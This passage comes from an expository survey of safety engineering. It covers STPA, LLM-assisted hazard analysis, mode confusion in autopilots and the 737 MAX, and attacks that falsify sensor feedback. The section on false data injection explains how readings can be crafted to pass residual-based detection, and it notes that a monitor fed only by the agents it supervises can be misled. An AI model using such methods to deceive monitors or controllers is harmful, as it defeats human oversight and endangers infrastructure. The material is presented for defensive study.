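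STPA also produces no probabilities. Thomas's 2012 report argues that for many causes, probabilities would mean little. There are no data on how often requirements are wrong, and engineers should correct any requirement they know is wrong. Before the Three Mile Island accident, people thought the plant's procedures were safe, so any estimate of the chance of a serious flaw would probably have been far too low. Calculations can also create false confidence by treating related failures as independent. Engineers working on the space shuttle Challenger believed that two seals protected a joint independently, but cold weather affected both.

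This reply is persuasive for flawed software and procedures but weaker for sensors, whose failure rates engineers can often measure. A railway that can afford only one new sensor has to decide which of several missing signals matters most, and it cannot do so from a list of scenarios without likelihoods. Engineers can use STPA to find the scenarios and then estimate probabilities for those where they have data.

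Harel's *STPD* (2026) raises the more basic objection that designers cannot foresee every hazardous scenario in a complex system whose parts and surroundings keep changing. The number of possible states also grows exponentially, so twenty facts with two possible values each already give more than a million contexts.

Thomas's thesis describes ways to handle the large number of cases. Analysts can begin with broad categories such as "emergency" and add detail only where it matters. They can also merge rows and have a computer fill in tables from a few rules, such as "opening the doors of a moving train is always unsafe". Thomas reports tables with hundreds of rows made this way. He also links each detailed entry to a hazard, so that analysts can see which parts to revise when a design or its environment changes. These methods do not help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

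For such dangers, Harel proposes that the system check itself while running. Designers would define a limited number of operating scenarios, each with its permitted settings, and the system would monitor whether all its parts were working under the same scenario. If it could not identify the current scenario with confidence, it would switch to a safe mode. In one of his examples, a 2001 incident near Kandahar, Afghanistan, a battery change reset a GPS unit, which then gave its own coordinates instead of the target's. Under Harel's proposal, a system directing an air strike would not permit the setting the unit had returned to.

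Harel acknowledges that his proposal depends on how well designers define the scenarios, does not correct software bugs or defective sensors, and still needs empirical testing. It also depends on observability, because a monitor that receives the same feedback in two scenarios cannot detect that the system is in the wrong one. Some systems also have no safe mode to switch to.

### Automating STPA with language models

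Much of STPA involves working through long lists of controllers and commands, so researchers have tried giving the task to large language models. In an early study, Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT to analyze automatic emergency braking in cars and a system that manages electricity demand, then compared its answers with published analyses by human experts. They tried three arrangements, ranging from a single request to repeated exchanges between ChatGPT and the experts.

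ChatGPT alone was too unreliable, but the researchers concluded that experts who consulted it frequently might do better than experts working alone. Prompts designed for STPA made its answers more relevant but less comprehensive. The study dates from 2023, so its results for ChatGPT working alone are weak evidence about current models. It also went only as far as identifying unsafe control actions, so it did not test whether ChatGPT could find missing feedback in the fourth step.

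In later tools, ordinary software controls the procedure and the language model fills in the content. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. For each entry, the model must either describe an unsafe action or explain why none applies, so it cannot skip any.

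The results varied greatly between models. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system across emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and an automatic landing system, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. A longer list is not necessarily better, because the number of blank entries depends on how many controllers and commands the model put in the control structure, and no human experts judged the results.

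Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. The controllers included the language model, the software that checks its answers and the engineer who uses the tool. The hazards they found included an unlogged request to the model, a change of model version partway through an analysis, and a misleading system description that steers the result. Several of these are observability problems. Without a log, a report may look the same whether one version of the model produced it or two. The researchers therefore made the tool record every request, the model version and the instructions it used.

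From these hazards, Tetteh and colleagues derived eight rules for running the tool, alongside 21 rules for how it should write an analysis. They then had language models analyze the tool and searched the results for phrases corresponding to each rule. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight rules for running the tool, while GPT-4o and its smaller version covered three. They concluded that the model's ability was the limiting factor.

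Their other results complicate this conclusion. The weaker pair covered six of the eight when it received no rules. It covered all eight when the researchers expanded the tool's description from 227 words to 490 without adding any components. Longer texts contain more phrases that can match, so the score partly measures length. In an earlier trial, coverage appeared to rise sharply with the fullest set of rules, but the researchers report that the effect disappeared when they repeated the test under more controlled conditions.

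In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke errors such as invented safety standards or overconfident conclusions, and scored the tool's answers from 0 to 2. The 21 writing rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The researchers wrote the scoring guide themselves, and safety engineers have not yet checked it.

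The tool produces losses, hazards, a control structure, unsafe control actions and safety constraints, but not loss scenarios. An engineer still has to work out which feedback could be missing, late or wrong, and whether the controller could tell apart the contexts that require different commands.

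## Interfaces that hide what the automation is doing

When a person supervises an automated system, part of the process state is inside the machine. A pilot may know an aircraft's altitude, speed and heading and still be unable to predict where it will go, because that also depends on the autopilot's mode. A mode is a setting that changes how an automated system responds to the same input. Lifting a foot off the accelerator, for example, slows a car in ordinary driving but not under cruise control.

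Mode confusion occurs when a system is in one mode and its operator thinks it is in another. It often leads to what Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, calls automation surprises, in which the system does something the operator did not expect.

Operators base their expectations on a user model, an understanding of how the machine responds in each mode. They build it from manuals, training and experience. To apply it, they also need an interface that shows them enough about the machine's current state.

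### What a display can and cannot repair

Whether an interface or a user model is good enough depends on the task. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, illustrate this with a machine that goes from a starting state to a final state when the user triggers an event, taking one of two routes depending on an internal condition. If the user only has to get the machine to the final state, they can ignore the condition, because both routes end there. But a user who has to send it by the second route must know that the condition decides the route and be able to see whether the condition holds.

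| | User knows that the condition decides the route | User does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Display shows the condition** | The user can do the task reliably | The user sees the reading but has no reason to act on it |
| **Display does not show it** | The user knows what to look for but cannot find it | The user needs both a display and training |

Training cannot replace the missing display, because the two cases look the same to users however well they understand the machine. But it can teach them to use other information, or to choose a command that is safe in both cases. Airlines do the latter when they teach pilots a memorised pitch and thrust for flying without airspeed readings.

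A display cannot make up for a concept that users lack. If they believe that the machine always takes the second route, a lamp showing the condition that determines the route means nothing to them. Designers can reduce what users need to know by displaying a consequence instead of a raw value. For example, a lamp labelled "second route" is easier to use than one labelled with the name of an internal variable.

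### The altitude-capture problem

Degani and colleagues applied their scheme to the autopilot of a modern airliner, working out its behaviour from extensive simulator flights. The pilot sets a target altitude with a dial and a rate of climb with a wheel. In Vertical Speed mode, the aircraft climbs at the selected rate and levels off at the target. If the pilot sets the target below the aircraft's current altitude during a climb, the autopilot has no altitude at which to level off, so the aircraft keeps climbing indefinitely.

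As the aircraft nears its target altitude, the autopilot switches by itself to Capture mode, which levels the aircraft off gently. If the pilot turns the altitude dial during the capture, the autopilot compares the new setting with the altitude where the capture began, not the aircraft's current altitude. In a climb, a setting above that starting altitude becomes the new target. A setting below it cancels the capture, and the aircraft keeps climbing with no altitude limit.

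Suppose an aircraft is climbing through 9,500 feet and beginning to level off for 10,000 when the pilot selects 9,300. What the aircraft does next depends on the altitude at which the capture began.

| Capture began at | What the autopilot does | What the training manual implies | What a pilot might expect from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 feet | Descends to 9,300 feet and levels off | Climb without limit | Level off at 9,300 feet |
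| 9,400 feet | Climbs without limit | Climb without limit | Level off at 9,300 feet |

No display on the aircraft retains the altitude at which the capture began, and pilots cannot work it out from the other instruments, at least if the autopilot slows the climb at a constant rate. According to Degani and colleagues' formula, the capture begins when the distance left to the target equals v²/2a, where v is the rate of climb and a is the vertical deceleration during the level-off. A faster climb therefore triggers an earlier capture. An aircraft that starts levelling off 1,000 feet below its target was climbing about 29 per cent faster than one that starts 600 feet below, since the square root of 1,000/600 is about 1.29.

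During the capture, however, the rate of climb depends only on the distance left to climb. At 9,500 feet both aircraft have 500 feet left, so they climb at the same rate. Their altitude, mode and target also match, and only their histories differ.

A pilot could in theory watch for the change to Capture mode and note the altimeter reading at that moment. Rushby (2001), who later analyzed the same autopilot in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, considers this incompatible with a pilot's other duties and with the purpose of automation. The interface therefore fails the test of immediate observability that Oishi and colleagues set for safety-critical systems.

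The user model that the manufacturer taught was also wrong. Degani and colleagues deduced from the training manual that any setting below a climbing aircraft's present altitude should cancel the capture. This is false when the capture began below the new setting, and the error leads only to unexpected level-offs. Rushby considers another model that pilots could plausibly form from common cases, in which the autopilot always goes to the altitude on the dial. That model leads only to unexpected climbs. No compromise between the two can always be right, because the outcome depends on the altitude at which the capture began, and the display doesn't show it.

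A crew reported an unexpected climb of this kind in 1989. Their aircraft was already in Capture mode, passing 26,500 feet on its way to 27,000, when air traffic control told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, by which time they were at 28,500 feet. At that rate, they had been above 27,000 feet for about five minutes.

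This incident is only limited evidence that the missing display contributed to the failure. The new setting was 2,500 feet below the aircraft and almost certainly below the altitude at which the capture had begun. A pilot who knew the manual's rule could therefore have predicted the climb without knowing exactly where the capture started. The crew's user model, the slow climb and the absence of an altitude warning probably each contributed more than the hidden altitude.

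### Searching for surprises by computer

An autopilot has too many combinations of settings for anyone to check by hand, so researchers use model checking. They describe both the machine and the user model as lists of states, with rules for how events move each from one state to another. A program then runs both descriptions through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which they no longer match.

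For the altitude-capture problem, Rushby represented the aircraft's altitude as eleven levels and had it move one level at a time. One variable recorded whether the autopilot had a limit on its climb or descent, and another whether the pilot would believe it had one. The program explored a few hundred states in a fraction of a second and found a sequence that made the two variables differ. After Rushby changed a couple of lines to represent the manual's version of the rules, the program found a mismatch in the opposite direction.

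Degani and colleagues use a related check that combines the machine and the user model into a single description. It requires that every change the machine can make have a counterpart in the user model, and that events that look the same to the user not lead to results that differ in a way that matters for the task. The autopilot fails the second requirement in Capture mode, because "turn the altitude dial" can lead to either a limited or an unlimited climb. It fails again in one form of Hold Altitude mode, when the pilot moves the vertical-speed wheel. In both cases the machine is perfectly predictable, and the result is ambiguous only to someone who sees just part of its state.

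Test pilots can fly only a small number of simulated missions, whereas a model checker covers every possible sequence of events, but with a much simpler model of the pilot. Rushby argues that exploring a simplified model completely generally finds more problems than exploring the real system partially. His evidence comes from checking computer hardware and communication protocols, where neither the model nor the real system includes a person.

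Analysts also have to guess the user model, because they cannot inspect a pilot's beliefs directly. A disagreement with one plausible model can reveal a possible surprise, but agreement with that model does not prove the interface safe. The method does not account for pilots who have trouble remembering the right model or have too much to attend to.

### Computing the smallest sufficient display

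Designers do better to compute which of the machine's internal states the operator can safely treat as the same than to display them all. A full display would remove every ambiguity, but few people could use it.

Degani and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that has three buttons and four states, one of which is dangerous. In state 1, the first button leads to the dangerous state and the second is safe. In states 2 and 3, the first button is safe and the second leads to the dangerous state. The third button is safe in all three states. The operator has to distinguish state 1 from states 2 and 3, but doesn't have to tell states 2 and 3 apart. One lamp, lit only in state 1, therefore gives the operator enough information to avoid the dangerous state.

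Degani and Heymann (2007), in *Toward Automatic Generation of User Interfaces*, give a general procedure. Designers first sort the machine's internal states into classes that the operator has to tell apart. Two states can then share an indication if they meet three conditions:

1. They belong to the same class.
2. The operator can trigger the same events in both.
3. Any sequence of events that starts from the two states leads to pairs that also meet the first two conditions.

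The computer lists every pair of states and removes those that fail either of the first two conditions. It then removes any pair from which a single event leads to a pair already removed, and repeats this until no more pairs can be removed. The example has 18 states and therefore 153 pairs. The surviving pairs form eight overlapping groups, and six of these are enough to include every state. After the researchers removed events that made no difference to the user, 6 modes and 12 transitions remained, compared with 18 states and 42 transitions in the machine.

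A correct interface must also never show the wrong mode, omit a change the operator can trigger, or offer a command the machine will not carry out.

The computation leaves some design decisions to people. In the example, two sets of six groups would work, and the designers have to decide which is easier to understand. Someone also has to decide which states the operator must distinguish. Cars with automatic gearboxes show "D" without showing which gear is engaged, which is enough for most driving. Pilots sometimes want to know about internal changes that do not alter the main mode, so a common solution is to make the mode label blink while they happen. A display designed for normal operation may lack information that operators need to diagnose a fault.

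For the altitude-capture problem, the right display depends on whether the pilot needs to know the result of turning the altitude dial before or after turning it. Rushby suggests a light beside the altitude window that is on whenever the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude. This would show the result after the pilot turns the dial, but it would not help the pilot predict it. To help with prediction, the display would have to mark the altitude at which the capture began.

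Changing the autopilot could make such a mark unnecessary. Rushby also suggests that turning the dial during a capture should put the aircraft into Change Level mode, which always takes it to the selected altitude. The crew in the 1989 incident proposed that the autopilot should never climb above the last assigned altitude after a pilot selects a lower one. Rushby agrees that this would have prevented the unwanted climb, but thinks it still would not give pilots a simple and accurate user model.

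### Too little information and too much

An indication can be present but too slight or too late to help. In a NASA study that Rushby describes in the 2002 paper, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators, and aircraft departed from their assigned altitude in five cases. In one, the crew of an MD-88 had set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain changed the climb mode. Three seconds later, the autopilot began its altitude capture and cancelled the armed altitude limit, which it no longer needed. A tenth of a second after that, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the capture as well.

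The aircraft passed 5,000 feet climbing at about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm", and levelled off at about 5,500. The limit had armed but then disarmed. The only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable to this mistake was one small display window changing from "ALT" to blank.

A more prominent indication might help other crews, but nobody can read and respond to one in a tenth of a second. In this case, the remedy would have to be a different rule, such as keeping the altitude limit when the pilot changes the rate of climb. The study shows that trained crews can run into such problems under realistic conditions, but not how often they happen in service or whether a fuller display would have prevented them.

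More indications can make an interface worse. Degani and Heymann argue that superfluous information makes it harder for users to focus on what is important and recognise meaningful patterns. Their procedure reduces the number of modes, but it does not measure how much information a person can absorb during an emergency.

Touch can inform pilots without giving them more to read. For test pilots who missed the feel of the joystick, Gopinath's idea was to drive it from a state estimate. The autopilot would keep control of the aircraft's surfaces, and a switch would return control to the pilot. The same state estimator could therefore support both automatic control and the pilot's awareness.

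Gopinath presents this as a recollection and gives no results from flight tests. The pilots' discomfort suggests precise control had removed feedback they valued, but it does not show that they flew less safely. Artificial feel would also be only as accurate as the estimate used to produce it. If a faulty sensor corrupted the estimate, the pilot would feel the wrong forces and might trust them more readily than a number on a screen.

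### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. In both accidents, a sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. An automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) then repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

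The Lion Air pilots did not know about MCAS. According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, the head of Indonesia's accident investigation agency said that neither the flight manual nor crew training included any information about it. The agency wrote in its report, which The Independent quotes, that this made it difficult for the crew to diagnose problems and apply the corrective procedures. The captain of the same aircraft's previous flight had reported that the speed trim system was running in the wrong direction. He attributed what he saw to the closest function he knew, since speed trim also moves the stabiliser automatically.

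The interface did not supply the missing information. Wheels beside the pilots' knees turn whenever the stabiliser moves, but speed trim also turns them in normal flight, so their movement did not identify MCAS. Boeing had intended the aircraft to display a message when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which the Lion Air aircraft did not have. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports the investigators' finding that, without the message, the crew could not document the sensor error and maintenance staff did not learn from them that the sensor was miscalibrated.

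In the terms of Degani and colleagues, both the display and the user model were inadequate. Even so, the crew of the previous flight had landed safely with help from a third pilot travelling on the flight deck. They used the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. Switching it off was safe whether MCAS or some other electrical fault was moving the stabiliser, so they did not need a correct diagnosis. But the maintenance log did not mention that they had used the checklist, or that the captain's control column had been shaking continuously to warn of a stall. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the next crew and the mechanics in Jakarta therefore lacked this information.

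The pilots had no indication that identified MCAS, but they had many others to deal with. The faulty sensor also triggered a false stall warning and disagreements between the instruments. On the Ethiopian flight, alarms shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions on Boeing 737* (2019).

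The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that pilots' responses in both accidents did not match what Boeing had assumed in the aircraft's hazard assessments, and that the combined alerts did not prompt the crews to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Aerospace America adds that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all the alerts together. A test in which only the stabiliser malfunctions presents a much clearer problem than the accident crews faced.

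A message that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the common source of several alarms. That would have been more useful than another alarm about the effects, which might only have added to the noise. The message could have helped most on the ground, where mechanics had time to act on it before the final flight.

Factors other than the interface also contributed to the accidents. The Indonesian investigators criticised the Lion Air crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication, noting that similar weaknesses had appeared in training. Before the second accident, Boeing and US regulators had given airlines instructions for responding to the fault. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, as the instructions required, but could not turn the trim wheel by hand at high speed. Shortly before the crash the electric trim was back on, and MCAS pushed the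 nose down again. With a better user model, the crew had found the right switch, but they also needed enough control over the stabiliser to recover.

Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column. The system doesn't need to identify the faulty sensor, because it can stay off whenever the two disagree. Boeing also updated its manuals and training, but the software changes are more dependable because they limit the harm even if a crew never works out what has happened.

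### How operators come to hold a wrong belief

STPA lists a wrong process model among the causes of an unsafe command, but "the pilot had the wrong mental model" does not tell a designer what to change. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, therefore extended the method to examine why an unsafe action may seem appropriate to the person taking it. For each unsafe action, analysts ask three questions:

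- How did the operator choose this action?
- What did the operator believe about the state of the process, how it behaves and its surroundings?
- How did those beliefs form, and why did later feedback not correct them?

The third question covers both the operator's initial beliefs and any updates to them. A pilot may start with a false belief from a manual, or start with a true one and miss a mode change. Both pilots would have a wrong model when they acted, but the first case calls for better training and the second for a more noticeable indication.

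France and Thomas demonstrated the extension with scenarios from Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. After ice had blocked the airspeed probes and the autopilot had disconnected, one pilot raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and the crew did not lower the nose enough to recover.

The stall warning may have made the crew's beliefs harder to correct. The aircraft's computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning. The warning could therefore be silent either in normal flight or in a very deep stall. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the airspeed reading rose and the warning came back, so the correct action could seem to make things worse.

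Nobody can establish what the pilots believed. They may have thought the aircraft was not stalled (a belief about its state) or that its computers would prevent a stall (a belief about its behaviour). The computers do prevent stalls in normal operation, but they stopped doing so after the airspeed readings failed. After an accident, the extension can produce several such explanations without showing which is true. This matters less during design, because engineers can guard against each of them. France's Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Engineering for humans*, also uses the extension to compare how several designs would affect an operator's behaviour.

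Similar problems occur in cars. Thomas (2018) discusses an electronic gear lever that returns to the same central position after every shift, so its position does not show the driver which gear is engaged. The US road safety regulator criticised its "poor tactile and visual feedback", which made it easier to select the wrong gear by accident. A driver who wrongly thinks the car is in park may get out, and the car may roll away.

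Driver assistance adds modes that can change without any action by the driver. Suppose a car's lane-centring function switches off when its camera loses the lane markings, while its cruise control keeps working. On a straight road, the car may behave almost as before, so a driver who misses a small change in the display may not realise that lane centring is off until the next bend. Better training would help a driver who did not know that the two functions can switch off separately, but it would not make the change easier to notice.

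Engineers found a remedy for the gear lever that works whatever gear the driver thinks the car is in. Thomas notes that the Audi A8 has a similar lever, but its software applies the parking brake if the driver gets out. Lane centring has no equally simple default, because stopping in a lane of moving traffic is dangerous.

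## Feedback falsified by an attacker

Engineers design most sensor checks to catch random faults. A broken meter rarely gives a reading that fits all the others, so comparing readings tends to expose it. An attacker, however, can choose false readings that agree with each other and match what the controller would receive if the process were in a safer state. The real state is then unobservable, even though the sensors may all be working.

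Much of the research on such attacks concerns electricity grids. A grid's control centre runs a state estimator, which finds the state that best fits the readings from meters across the network. Operators use the estimate to plan for problems such as the loss of a generator. Software also compares each reading with the value that the estimated state would produce, and reports bad data if the differences, called residuals, are too large.

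### False data that passes the check

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows the grid's configuration can get past this check. They used a simplified linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here z lists the meter readings, x the state variables and e the ordinary measurement errors. The matrix H, which depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, gives the readings that each state would produce. The estimate is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The software raises an alarm if the length of the residual vector, z − Hx̂, exceeds a threshold.

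Suppose the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any list of errors in the state variables. The new estimate and the new residual are:

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c  
(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings are what the meters would have sent if the state had been x + c. The estimate therefore moves by c and the residual stays the same, so the false readings pass the residual check whenever the true ones would have.

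For example, suppose lines 1 and 2 carry power into a substation, line 3 carries the total out, and line 1 can safely carry 35 megawatts.

| Case | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | What the control centre can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 40 | 20 | 60 | Line 1 is overloaded |
| Attacker changes meter 1 | 30 | 20 | 60 | The readings do not add up |
| Attacker changes meters 1 and 3 | 30 | 20 | 50 | Everything looks normal |

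When the attacker changes only meter 1, the best estimate differs from each reading by about 3.3 megawatts. These residuals are too large to come from meters accurate to within 1 megawatt. Changing meters 1 and 3 together corresponds to c = (−10, 0) and adds nothing to the residuals. The operators then see the same readings they would see if line 1 carried 30 megawatts, so they have no reason to reduce the flow.

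The attacker must know H and control every meter whose reading has to change. In this example, an attack takes two meters, and any two will do. In general, Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always mount an undetected attack, where m is the number of readings and n the number of state variables. An attacker who can choose the meters often needs far fewer, because each reading depends on only a few state variables. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, changing 10 was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable.

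Real attacks would be harder. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that a grid's configuration changes often, that normally only the control centre knows it, and that many meters are in protected substations. The linear model is also less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice something wrong. A reading of 30 megawatts would look suspicious if line 1 usually carried 40 at that hour. An attacker could avoid this by waiting until the false value seemed ordinary.

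More recent research suggests that the attacker needs less knowledge than this. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, extend the result to the nonlinear equations that describe real grids more accurately. The residual measures how far the readings are from physically possible ones, so false readings that are close enough can pass however the attacker found them. They built software that learns to produce such readings from past measurements and the general form of the equations, without the details of the particular grid, and tested it on simulated grids of up to 200 buses (points where lines meet). A real attacker would still have to obtain the past measurements and alter the live ones.

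Detectors that learn from measurements have little advantage over attackers who learn from the same data, according to *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026). The paper proposes a detector that also uses the grid's layout. This should help against attackers who do not know the layout, but in the linear model, an attacker who knew the measurement matrix H exactly could still falsify the data without creating a detectable inconsistency.

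### Recovering the true state

Detecting an attack does not reveal the true state of the process. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) points out that parts of a grid may become unobservable even after operators have detected false data. To recover the state, the controller needs enough redundant sensors to identify which readings are reliable.

Suppose an attacker can falsify up to s sensors, and the controller does not know which. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a linear system s-sparse observable if it remains observable after the removal of any s sensors. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) restates a theorem that the controller can determine the state if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

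Suppose an attacker can falsify up to s sensors, and two states produce different records on only 2s sensors. In the first state, the attacker changes the records of half of these sensors to match the second state. In the second state, the attacker changes the records of the other half to match the first. The controller receives the same records in both cases, and either state could have produced them with s sensors falsified. If the two states differed on more than 2s sensors, no set of records could fit both with at most s sensors falsified.

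The simplest case is a tank with several gauges that all measure its level. The safe limit is 10 metres, and an attacker can falsify the readings of two gauges.

| Gauges | Readings (metres) | Falsified if the level is 9.5 | Falsified if the level is 10.5 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 9.5, 9.5, 10.5, 10.5, 10.5 | 3 | 2 | The level is 10.5 |
| Four | 9.5, 9.5, 10.5, 10.5 | 2 | 2 | It could be either |

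Removing any four of the five gauges still leaves one to measure the level, whereas a set of four would have none left. More generally, *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) explains that no method can reliably reconstruct the state once an attacker controls half the sensors or more.

Many systems tolerate far fewer falsified sensors because their sensors are not interchangeable. A rail vehicle with three position sensors and ten speedometers tolerates only one. To tolerate two, it would have to remain observable after losing any four sensors, but losing all three position sensors leaves only speedometers, which fail the rank test for observability.

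Detecting an attack takes less redundancy than recovering the state. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) requires the system to remain observable after the removal of as many sensors as the attacker can falsify, whereas recovery requires it to remain observable after the removal of twice as many. Four gauges can therefore expose up to three false readings, because the remaining gauge will disagree with them. Detection is enough for the tank, since the controller can stop the feed whenever the gauges disagree. An aircraft crew may have no equally safe response when some airspeed readings indicate that the aircraft is flying too slowly and others that it is flying too fast.

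### What the guarantee assumes

The designer has to choose s, the maximum number of gauges assumed to be falsified, and cannot confirm that choice from the readings. If an attacker falsifies three of the five gauges, the controller will accept the wrong level as correct. Five gauges also offer little protection if they all send their readings through one computer that the attacker controls.

The standard theorem assumes that the attacker falsifies the same sensors throughout the estimation period. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) defends this assumption by arguing that the time needed to take over a sensor is usually not negligible compared with the time needed to estimate the state, and that an attacker who has taken over a sensor is likely to keep it throughout. The theorem also assumes that the attacker cannot change the commands sent to the process. If the attacker can change some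 of them, it must be possible to determine the state from the sensors even when some inputs are unknown. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) sets out this stronger condition.

Exact recovery also requires noiseless sensors, as *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) makes clear. With noisy sensors, an attacker can hide small errors among the ordinary ones. Even without noise, checking the condition can take an impractical amount of computation, because the obvious method tests every set of 2s sensors. A system with 30 sensors, of which five may be false (s = 5), has about 30 million such sets.

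Protecting particular sensors can relax the condition considerably. If the protected sensors determine the state by themselves, an attacker who falsifies all the others still cannot mislead the controller. In the substation example, securing any two of the three meters would be enough. Engineers with a limited budget may therefore gain more by securing a few well-chosen sensors than by adding many unprotected ones.

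In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) calculates the benefit of measurements that an attacker cannot influence in a mobile phone network. A monitor watches the program that runs the network and hands control to a simpler, verified program when the network approaches an unsafe state. Some of the monitor's measurements come from handsets, which an attacker can easily obtain, and others come from inside the base stations. In the example network, three such protected measurements from base stations raised the number of false channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

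The monitor needs only the part of the state that determines whether the network is safe. Al-Eryani therefore combines the condition on 2s sensors with functional observability, as Montanari and colleagues define it. The example network could tolerate one false channel if the monitor had to recover the full state, two if it had to detect an outage in a single cell, and three if it needed only the total load. However, an error of a fraction of a per cent in the model could change the calculated tolerance by a factor of three.

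When the condition fails, a cautious monitor can list every state consistent with the readings and switch to the verified program if any of them is unsafe. This keeps the network safe if the measurements are noise-free, but it lets an attacker force unnecessary switches. A monitor that reads only messages from the software agents it supervises is more vulnerable, because those agents can influence all its feedback.

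Securing a sensor's signal does not guarantee a useful reading. Al-Eryani gives the example of a handset that accurately reports a condition its owner has deliberately created. Similarly, someone can hold a warm cloth against a thermometer and give a heating controller a misleading reading without touching its software. Encryption and digital signatures would not detect either attack.

In another defence, known as watermarking, the controller adds small, secret variations to its commands and checks that the readings respond as expected. This can expose an attacker who replays old readings. But it works only if the controller can vary its commands safely, and an attacker who discovers the variations can imitate the expected response.

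### Stuxnet and attacks on operator displays

Stuxnet, malware discovered in June 2010, damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reports that both the operators and the alarm software received readings that suggested normal operation. The feedback therefore gave the operators no reason to intervene.

Nourian and Madnick (2014), in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems*, analyzed the attack using STAMP. They concluded that the plant's designers assumed the control system would always receive correct results, so they included no proper way to verify them. Nourian and Madnick recommended verification at every level, from the whole system down to individual devices. Because they already knew what had happened, their analysis does not show that STAMP would have revealed the danger beforehand. A verification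 signal that passed through the same compromised equipment would have been no more trustworthy than the original readings.

Stuxnet is no longer the only known case. In April 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies issued a warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, which they updated in July. It describes attackers who interfered with industrial controllers and changed the data on operators' displays. In a few cases, this disrupted operations and caused financial losses. Trend Micro's *Federal Agencies Warn of Ongoing PLC Exploitation Against Critical U.S. Infrastructure* adds that staff could not see from their screens that anything was wrong.

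ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), which summarises research by the security group Unit 42, reports that the controllers were directly reachable from the internet. The attackers, whose targets included American water utilities, did not need to discover an unknown software flaw. Extra sensors do little good if an attacker can change the display that shows all their readings. Disconnecting the controllers from the internet would block this route, and a gauge at the tank would give staff feedback that does not pass through the display.

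### Falsified signals in STPA

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extends STPA to deliberate attacks with a method called STPA-Sec. Analysts who use it concentrate on the vulnerable states that an attacker could exploit and on how the system came to allow them, instead of starting with a list of threats.

In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas treat a falsified signal as another possible cause of a wrong process model. When analysts ask why feedback might be inadequate, they also ask how an adversary could forge, alter or intercept it. For example, an airliner's automatic brakes may stay off after landing because their controller's process model wrongly indicates that the aircraft is still in the air. This error, and so the same unsafe control action, can result from wheels skimming over water on the runway, a failed wheel-speed sensor or a low speed reading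 forged by an attacker.

Accidental faults and attacks can require different remedies, because two independent sensors are unlikely to fail together by chance but an attacker may be able to falsify both. A second speed measurement protects a train's door controller against locked wheels, but much less against an attacker if both measurements travel over one network or can be altered from the same maintenance laptop. For each pair of contexts that require different commands, analysts could therefore count how many signals an attacker would have to change to make one look like the other.

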